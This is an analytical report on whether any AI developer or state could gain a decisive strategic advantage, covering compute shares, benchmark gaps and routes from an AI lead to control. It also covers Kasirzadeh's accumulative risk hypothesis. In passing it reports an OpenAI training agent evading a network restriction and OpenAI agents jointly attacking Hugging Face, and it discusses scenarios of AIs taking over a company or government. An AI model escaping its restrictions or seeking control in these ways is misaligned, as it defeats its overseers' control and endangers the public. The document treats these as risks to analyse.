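Many people nevertheless believe that China is catching up. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) made that claim in its headline in September. A month later, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate is based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

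The percentage gap on a single benchmark tends to shrink as all models approach the maximum score, even if the follower is still as many months behind. Other tests from the same autumn show a much larger gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. It also cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is almost exactly the average gap since 2023. This evidence suggests that the gap had neither closed nor grown much by the autumn.

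Tom's Hardware reports estimates that Chinese developers' lag behind American ones could grow to nine months. The US government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. American developers have also made distillation harder, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depended on distillation, and Chinese developers have recovered from longer lags before.

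Chips are probably the main constraint. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says the US has around ten times as much computing power as China and attributes the seven-month American lead to this advantage. But developers of leading models have been increasing their training compute four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold advantage is worth 17 to 20 months of that growth (own arithmetic). If Chinese developers are only seven months behind, they must be getting more from each chip, learning from American work, or concentrating their computing power on fewer projects.

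It also takes less computing power to match a leading model than to build it first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost the same index score as GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier. Epoch's estimates imply that DeepSeek trained its model with about a seventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

Other supposed Chinese advantages probably matter less. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) that power is of little use without advanced chips. Qian also finds little sign of a brain drain to China. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

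Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to feel comfortable, and nobody had a clear answer. It is also unclear how long a lead an AI developer would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Seven months is a long lead for this industry, but it is shorter than most of the lags in nuclear weapons and missiles that Bostrom collected, and none of those lags let one side dominate the other.

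### Who has the computing power

Since AI research runs on chips, computing power is a better guide to the next few years than a model ranking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025. It uses H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The shares in the last column are this report's own calculations, based on Epoch AI's best guess of about 16 million units worldwide.

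| Developer | Units used, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

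OpenAI's apparent lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Economists often measure a market's concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the companies' squared shares. The result is the number of equal-sized companies that would make the market just as concentrated. For these five companies it is 4.5, close to the maximum of five (own arithmetic). A fall towards 1 would mean that one developer was taking over. The calculation leaves out Chinese developers, which Epoch does not yet cover.

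These shares also roughly show how far the leader is from the net share of new discoveries it would need in Kokotajlo's model. OpenAI had 28 per cent of the five developers' computing power, and Google DeepMind had 26. If discoveries came only from these five, in proportion to computing power, and each developer kept its own secret, OpenAI's net share would be under 3 per cent. It would then need more than a century to get 3,000 ideas ahead at 1,000 new ideas a year, and over 11 years at 10,000 (own arithmetic). Computing power is a crude proxy for discoveries, but the gap is large enough that OpenAI should still fall short even if the estimate is considerably wrong.

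The cost of staying competitive in AI development is rising quickly. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Few newcomers could match that. The *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that the largest two or three developers will each have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. That would be more concentrated than today, though two or three developers of equal size would still be rivals.

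Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. This is the clearest trend towards concentration in any of the measures, although that share is still divided among five companies.

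Google has the strongest position among them because it designs its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that these chips alone amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI uses. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, its direct competitor. If AI became valuable enough, Google might prefer to keep those chips for its own laboratory, and Anthropic would have to find replacements in a market with few sellers. Google's contracts and the income from them make this unlikely in ordinary times, but developers counted as independent would be less so in a crisis.

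Almost everyone else relies on Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that the biggest cloud and technology companies provide around half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips, so it has a strong commercial reason to supply all of its large customers. A government that wants to slow a rival country has a reason to restrict that country's access to chips. American export controls work only because so few companies control so much of the supply.

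In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for almost all of it. The split between the two is uncertain. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out smuggled chips, and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad counts towards whoever owns it. The American advantage is therefore probably smaller than ownership figures suggest.

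### Models that the public rankings miss

All public rankings depend on what developers choose to release. In June 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 from the public and released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could evaluate Mythos 5 independently. The safeguards also distorted the public model's scores. When they blocked a request, evaluators could count the task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer. The older model took over on about 8 per cent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, and on 2 per cent in a test of office work that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran before the launch. This probably had a small effect on Fable 5's overall score, but the effect would be larger in the fields that the safeguards cover, such as hacking.

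Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists an earlier unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 159.2 in April on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Anthropic had scored only ten models on that version, and its scale differs from Epoch's, so the score does not show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of every public model, let alone OpenAI's unreleased ones.

Comparisons of public models can mislead when one developer holds back much more than another. Chinese companies that publish their weights soon after training may look closer to the American frontier than they are, because American companies have better unreleased models. The same could be true between two American companies, and outsiders would have no way to tell. If OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld their best models for three months, the public gap between them would be about right, but three months out of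 date.

### What OpenAI's pauses did to its position

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons, which gives a rough idea of how far a delay sets back a company near the front. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which took first place on Epoch's index. At the usual rate of progress, scores rise about half a point in two weeks, far too little for the index to detect.

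The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* that OpenAI then said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the pause included tool use, it would also have stopped OpenAI's best models from helping with the company's research.

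Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index in late November, but OpenAI's pause began too late to explain how Anthropic got ahead. The two companies were level on the index in early September, and Anthropic took the lead with Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September, within a few days of the start of the pause. The pause may have made it harder for OpenAI to respond, setting it back a little over one index point for each month it lasted, provided that its rivals kept going.

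A company that is less than two months ahead should expect to lose its lead if it stops for three months. All the American developers together could stop for longer, since they are about seven months ahead of China. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead. A developer close to a decisive strategic advantage could stop for months without worrying about rivals.

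### What a move towards one dominant actor would look like

The best sign that one company is pulling ahead would be a lead over its nearest rival, measured in time, that grows over several rounds of releases. Holding first place for a year would be weaker evidence, since a company could do that by staying a week ahead. A jump in one company's share of computing power would be an early warning, especially if the extra chips went to research. In 2025, OpenAI's chips were split about evenly between research and serving customers. Moving half of the customers' share to research would increase its research computing by about 50 per cent without any new chips.

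A longer American lead over China would be evidence that one state was becoming dominant, but not that any one company or AI was pulling away. A longer open-weight lag would mean that everyone outside the leading companies had fallen further behind. The number of companies that train large models is the least useful measure, because a dozen followers two years behind would do little to restrain a leader.

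None of these measures can show what would happen if serious self-improvement began. Today's gaps are small partly because the leading companies have been improving at similar speeds, with similar methods and chips. If one company began to progress 1.9 times as fast, METR's figure for Anthropic, while the others continued at 14 points a year, a two-point lead would grow by about one point a month.

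The uncertainty ranges on Epoch's index are about 12 points wide, so the ranges of the two best models would take nine or ten months to stop overlapping (own arithmetic), by which time the leader would be about ten months ahead. If the leader kept its best models for its own research, the index would not reflect that progress until it released one.

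## Could a lead be turned into control?

Having a better AI model does not by itself give a company or country command of soldiers or the power to govern. Thorstad thinks nobody has explained in enough detail how an AI without near-magical intelligence would overpower humanity. The same objection applies to the idea that a company or country could use AI to dominate the world. The four main routes from a lead to control are better weapons, hacking, faster economic growth, and taking over a state that is already powerful.

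On every route, the size of the lead matters more than who is ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, criticise the idea that AI will at some point become good enough to defeat anyone whose AI is even slightly worse. They suggest that a country with AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals only just behind. On this view, a country could build the first superintelligence without gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

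### Military technology

The best-known argument for the military route is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

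He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated researchers might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress is ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But a one-year lead equals only ten years, and the current American lead over China, about seven months, equals only about six. For seven months to match the 20-to-30-year gap in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as usual (own arithmetic).

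The coalition had also built its weapons and trained its troops to use them before the war began. A superintelligence might design a better missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test it and make thousands. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a country is rather unlikely to be able to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, the comparatively slow progress in robotics is a serious obstacle.

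Winning a war is also easier than controlling the loser. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

The Gulf War is a poor guide to a war between great powers because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence. They note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city to do so. To dominate China, it would have to be confident of preventing almost any retaliation.

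Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make this possible. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces in secret, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel as an early sign of what missile defence can do. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of the 300 missiles.

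Against nuclear weapons, a 99 per cent success rate would not be nearly enough. If an enemy launched 300 warheads, a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one would let three through on average, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of stopping them all. To have a 97 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one (own arithmetic). This assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently, which is unrealistic because a single overlooked submarine could launch many warheads, while a successful attack on the enemy's command system might prevent any launch at all. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation and would have to rely on its AI's prediction.

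Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that AI could threaten a country's ability to strike back. Autonomous weapons might destroy command centres very quickly, and AI-based intelligence might reveal where missiles and submarines are. They add that deterrence could fail if a country merely believed its rivals had these abilities. Nuclear powers would have to keep their weapons readier to launch and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. They could also build more warheads or let junior commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. These responses would make domination harder and accidental war more likely.

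The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the clearest example of a large military lead that did not bring domination. The United States had only a few bombs at first and no long-range missiles to carry them. A reader of Grace's post doubted that all the American bombers would have got through Soviet air defences, and guessed that an attack would have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union refused because it expected to be outvoted. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

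A more ruthless government with a larger arsenal might have achieved more. But bombs take time to build, and the monopoly ended soon after the United States acquired large numbers of them. The same could happen to a country that was three years ahead in AI and needed two of those years to build the weapons its AI had designed.

### Cyber operations

Hacking avoids much of this delay because it needs no factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down older militaries by hacking alone, even before the systems were widely deployed.

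For hacking to bring control, the attacker would have to disable many separate systems at about the same time, including some not connected to the internet, and keep them disabled long enough to take advantage of it. An army whose radar fails for a day is vulnerable that day, but only to someone with forces ready to attack. Hacking therefore seems more useful as support for another route to control than as a route of its own.

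Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a very large impact, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers, and that states find it hard to cause damage that is both severe and well targeted. But people planned those attacks, and a superintelligence might plan them much better. It is still unknown whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The answer matters most in a contest between great powers, because their resources are fairly similar and a small advantage could be decisive.

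Rivals can respond by disconnecting important equipment, keeping manual backups, and using their own AI to find and repair flaws. An attacker that uses a new technique also risks revealing it, so a second strike may be much less effective than the first.

Hacking is a danger to the leader too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security for AI developers, on which only the highest level protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. If a rival state steals the leader's model and has people who can run and improve it, the leader quickly loses much of its lead. So a developer that hopes to dominate the world by hacking first needs very good defences of its own.

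In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took part together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So copies of an AI can act together, but outsiders can detect this, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### Economic growth

An actor that produced more than everyone else combined could probably buy or build enough weapons to dominate them. Christiano's 2014 estimate of a 10,000-fold rise in productivity for a billion-dollar team comes from this kind of reasoning. A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output at the time. Christiano acknowledged in a comment on Grace's post that this was only a modest fraction, and added that a team with a 1,000-fold rise would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

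AI companies have since become much larger. If one that now has revenue of $70 billion a year became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce $700 trillion a year, nearly six times current world output. The table shows how large a rise each actor would need if everyone else's output stayed the same. It is based on world output of $80 trillion and military spending of $1.8 trillion in 2014, and on $120 trillion and $2.7 trillion now (own arithmetic).

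| Actor | Yearly budget, revenue or output | Rise needed to match world military spending | Rise needed to match the rest of the world's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's team, 2014 | $1 billion | 1,800-fold | 80,000-fold |
| A leading AI company now (assumed revenue) | $70 billion | 40-fold | 1,700-fold |
| A country with a quarter of world output | $30 trillion | none | 3-fold |

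On that assumption, the rise a leading AI project needs has fallen almost 50-fold in twelve years, simply because the project has become bigger. But the company's figure is probably too low. Revenue overstates what an AI company itself produces, since much of it pays other firms for chips and electricity. To sell 1,700 times as much, a company would also have to cut its prices, so its revenue would rise by less than its productivity.

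On the other hand, nobody needs half of the world's output to take over. A reader replied to Christiano that a project could aim at a small but critical part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought a government was much more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than a company was to get away with stealing the world's wealth.

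His answer depends on governments noticing while they are still stronger than the company. Christiano himself described an exception. If AI research suddenly became far more important than everything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might own 90 per cent of what mattered. He thought this fairly unlikely, because the change would have to be fast and unexpected. Such a change seems even less likely to surprise anyone now that investors and governments are watching AI companies so closely.

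A large country would have a much easier task. Aschenbrenner thinks that growth could reach tens of per cent a year once robots do most physical work, and that the leaders' economies would far outgrow the others' within a decade. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, its output would match that of the rest of the world combined in less than five years. After ten years, it would have 77 per cent of world output.

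The result is very different if other countries can copy the leader. If the rest of the world starts growing by 30 per cent a year two years after the leading country does, the leader's share of world output rises to only 35 per cent and stays there. A two-year delay would give the leader a larger share only if growth kept accelerating. Suppose the leader's first doubling of output takes four years, and the next three take two years, one year and six months. If everyone else follows the same path two years behind, the leader has 61 per cent of world output after seven and a half years (own arithmetic in all three cases).

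So the economic route requires either growth that others cannot copy or growth that accelerates so much that a short head start is enough for control. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the first country to develop human-level AI would necessarily gain the most from it, because the gains might come from using AI throughout the economy. If AI spread gradually, as technology did in the Industrial Revolution, other states could probably keep up militarily. They could also refuse to sell the leading state minerals or machinery it could not produce itself.

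### Taking over a state from within

The table helps explain why Christiano accepts that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones.

Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, not by fighting it. Advanced technology would help, and perhaps some "skullduggery". He usually also assumes that AIs the company built or bought have already taken over the company.

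If this worked, a company that needed a 1,700-fold rise in productivity would gain control of a country that needed only a threefold rise. That makes it the most plausible route for a small group or a single AI. But gaining control of the country is only the first stage. Whoever secretly controlled the US government would still have to deal with China's nuclear weapons, which would be as hard for them as for any other government.

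Supporters of the idea that a lead could be turned into control often cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook, several hundred conquistadors defeated empires with millions of inhabitants. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had an army of about forty thousand men nearby when Francisco Pizarro's men captured him. Historians attribute the Spanish victories to the conquistadors' audacity, their firearms and horses, and divisions within the empires.

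Readers of Grace's post objected that the Spaniards had a great deal of help from local rebels, who joined them in large numbers, and from European diseases, which killed many of their opponents. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* supports both points. Pizarro's men made alliances with local peoples on their way to Cuzco, the Inca capital. Smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital in 1521, and the textbook says it contributed as much to the city's fall as Spanish military resources and strategy did.

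Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too. He thinks an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. The fate of the Spaniards' allies fits this picture well. After leading the victorious campaign against the Aztecs, Hernán Cortés imposed Spanish authority on the peoples who had fought beside him.

Disease is a harder problem for the analogy. Kokotajlo has argued that an empire that had lost nine tenths of its people would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. His critics reply that such an empire would also have lost its generals, its food supply and much of its ability to organise a defence. Kokotajlo's best answer is that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque conquered ports around the Indian Ocean without help from disease, but conquering a string of ports is much less than conquering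 an empire.

The conquests show that a small group can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents. They are weaker evidence that a modest lead in technology is enough, because technology was only one of several causes. They are also famous because they succeeded, so to estimate how often such attempts work, we would also need to count the small expeditions that failed.

One of Grace's readers doubted that an AI could learn politics quickly. He found that 155 government leaders had first taken office at an average age of 54, which he saw as a sign that influence over people takes decades to learn. But an AI does not have to become president to control a government. It might be enough for officials to rely on its advice, and an AI that talks to thousands of them at once could learn much faster than a politician.

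Automating the army and police would make this route much easier, because rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to obey. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular uprising. Katzke and Futerman argue that any AI powerful enough to give a country an advantage over its rivals would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to survive.

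The defenders here are mostly domestic. Courts and legislatures could insist that no single office controls the military's AI, and governments could buy from competing suppliers so that one compromised model would not affect every system. Foreign intelligence services would also have a strong interest in exposing a takeover. These defences work best before a state depends on one system.

### Sabotage and deterrence

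Rivals can act before the leader has better weapons or a larger economy. One of Grace's readers mentioned Operation Opera, in which Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A state that expected the leader to gain a decisive advantage from AI would have a similar reason to attack the leader's data centres.

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors turn this into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss at length. The theory is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence, others would stop it with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Because every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such threats would cost states much less than an AI race and be more likely to protect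 them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines what would keep this arrangement stable. States would have to be able to see and damage each other's projects. The projects would therefore need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Seeing and damaging a project is probably easiest while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide.

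Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow progress for a while but probably could not halt it permanently. Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but it does not stop people elsewhere from finding better algorithms and making better chips. Developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models without a huge data centre, perhaps by spreading the work over many places.

They also worry that if defences against hacking improve, states will no longer be able to sabotage a project quietly and will have only missiles left. A government might then start a nuclear war by bombing a data centre where it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence. Deterrence also requires every important government to believe that its rivals see superintelligence as a mortal threat and will act on that belief. A leader who thought AI was just another industry would not understand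 the warning.

Katzke and Futerman think a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they could win the race themselves. They think such a large project would probably be impossible to keep secret. If none of these conditions holds, a rival may decide that a limited attack is less dangerous than letting the project succeed, especially if it can use hacking or conventional weapons and hope to avoid nuclear retaliation.

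Sabotage therefore makes a slow, visible rise to dominance much less likely. It would be less effective against a very sudden rise, which is why Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military power.

### What this means for an AI race

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must win. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because any country could gain too much by breaking it, and a country that fell months behind might never catch up. He also argues that a comfortable lead is good for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safer, which a country two months ahead could not do. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he says, it could offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs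 and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for limits on dangerous AI.

This last step is the weakest. Amadori and colleagues note that supporters of this plan do not confidently predict that the democracies will win, and that many regard China as a serious competitor. The deal also comes late. China would have the strongest reason to attack just before the American victory became certain, and once it was certain, China could not force the United States to keep its promises.

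Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use game theory to compare racing with restraint. They start with payoffs that reflect the pro-racing view. They then lower the payoff for a race between two countries because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone because a decisive advantage is uncertain. The table gives the payoffs to one country.

| Outcome | The view of those who favour racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage |
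| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with the final payoffs. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. Racing is now no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. So a country that could not influence its rival should still race unless it was certain that the rival would not.

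Their case therefore rests mainly on the claim that countries do influence each other. Suppose the rival is certain to race if we do. Restraint is then the better choice if it brings the chance of the rival racing below one in three with the original payoffs, or below two in three with the final ones (own arithmetic). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these thresholds are only illustrative. But the thresholds show that two people can agree about the dangers of a race and still disagree about whether to race, if one of them thinks China will race regardless.

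Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country is certain to race. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence in public statements or investment that China is racing to human-level AI. They also argue that countries can use inspections and sanctions to make cheating less attractive.

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a country should prefer mutual restraint even to winning, because the winner would have to avoid a war, then keep control of its superintelligence, and then prevent whoever ran it from seizing power at home. They call this a trust dilemma, since each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. For example, if racing alone were worth only 2 in the table, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more likely to hold back than to race, even if neither could influence the other (own arithmetic).

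Barnett and Scher list seven hurdles for an American national project, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and converting better AI into a decisive advantage. If the project had an independent 90 per cent chance of clearing each one, it would have a 48 per cent chance of clearing all seven. At 80 per cent each, the chance would be 21 per cent (own arithmetic). But the chances are linked, because a very capable AI would make several hurdles easier to clear and others, such as keeping control of the AI, harder.

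Which hurdle the project fails matters a great deal to Bostrom's argument. If the project loses its lead, or rivals sabotage it in time, nobody gains a decisive advantage, but if it clears every other hurdle and then loses control of its AI, the AI may end up with the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this possibility to argue that a country is less likely to win a race than it thinks. That does not make AI takeover less worrying, because a country that loses the advantage in this way has already done most of what was needed to create it.

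## Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

If several AI developers stay within a few months of each other, none of them is likely to take over the world. Their products could still do enough harm between them to bring about a disaster. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that such a disaster could even be existential. A philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh, she contrasts two hypotheses:

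- **Decisive:** existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that either makes humanity extinct or reduces its potential beyond recovery.
- **Accumulative:** existential risk from AI builds up over a long time through a series of less severe disruptions. Together they wear down society's resilience until "some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse".

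The disruptions are harms that people usually call ethical or social, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Many researchers treat these harms as a separate subject from human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because social harms may grow into existential ones.

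### Two meanings of "decisive"

Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" as Ord did in 2020, when he described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. In this sense, the word describes how the catastrophe happens, whereas in Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" it describes how much power somebody has. Both senses apply to Kasirzadeh's main example, a superintelligence that destroys humanity to make as many paper clips as possible, but one can apply without the other.

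An actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage slowly. For example, a large country's economy might outgrow all others over a decade, until it produced most of the world's output. Its government might then impose a permanent dictatorship on the rest of the world through years of purchases, treaties and threats. Humanity would have lost its future to a dominant power, but there would be no identifiable moment when this happened.

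A sudden catastrophe can also happen without a dominant actor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes failures in which several AI systems interact and destabilise infrastructure or markets faster than people can respond. One example is a "flash war", in which two countries' automated defences might react to each other's moves and start a nuclear exchange within minutes, even though neither country could dominate the other.

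So even a complete refutation of Bostrom's premise would not refute the decisive hypothesis as Kasirzadeh defines it. A flash war remains possible when power is evenly spread, and may be more likely then, since it requires two well-armed rivals. Her definition mentions superintelligence, but she adds in a footnote that a narrower AI with extremely dangerous abilities could cause the same kind of event.

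Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses "decisive" more narrowly in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She says decisive risks come from agents who have centralised control over some means of destruction and act intentionally. Her example is nuclear war, which a few governments could start on purpose. On her reading, a flash war that nobody intended would not count as decisive, however abrupt.

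### How a small disturbance spreads

Kasirzadeh treats the world as a system whose parts affect one another, and she concentrates on large parts such as the economy, politics and the military. Market demand and investment influence which AI systems companies build, and those systems change how markets work. Governments steer research through funding and regulation, while AI-generated propaganda and AI surveillance affect who governs and how. Military uses of AI attract more money and research.

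In a system like this, a collapse begins with a disturbance in one part. The disturbance spreads to connected parts, and feedback amplifies it until it crosses a critical threshold, after which the system cannot return to normal by itself. Kasirzadeh's sources include a study of the large blackouts of 2003. In the American one, a few power lines in Ohio touched trees while a software fault kept the operators from noticing. Other lines took over the load, became overloaded and shut down in turn. Within hours, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

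On the accumulative path, earlier harms also make the system easier to push over the threshold. Vredenburgh's example is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. For a long time this seemed harmless, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the system could no longer absorb a shock, so a crisis did not require any single bank to be powerful enough to manipulate the world economy.

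Kasirzadeh contrasts the two paths in three respects:

| | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | One superintelligence, whose actions affect all of humanity | Many AI systems, each doing limited, local harm |
| Spread | Through all critical infrastructure, because the superintelligence can reach all of it | Through some parts of society, because only some depend on critical AI systems |
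| Development | Rapid, through feedback that the superintelligence starts and controls | Slow, through feedback in many directions between AI, the economy and politics |

The paper-clip machine illustrates the decisive path. It takes over factories, supply chains and power stations, and each gain helps it make the next one while people lose the ability to stop it. On the accumulative path, people have years to correct course, but they may not know they need to because each harm looks manageable.

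### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario she calls "perfect storm MISTER". The first version of the paper sets it in 2035 and the revised version in 2040. AI runs much of daily life by then, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. The letters stand for six kinds of harm:

- **Manipulation.** People can hardly tell real recordings from fake ones. Propaganda tailored to each person sways elections and stirs up unrest.
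- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Small private laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
- **Surveillance.** Governments of every political kind use AI to watch their citizens, often in the name of national security.
- **Trust erosion.** People who know they are under observation censor themselves. In several countries, they stop trusting the media and public institutions.
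- **Economic destabilisation.** AI helps to create deceptive financial products that are hard to tell from safe ones, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.
- **Rights infringement.** Breaches of privacy become routine, and AI systems single out some people for unjustified scrutiny.

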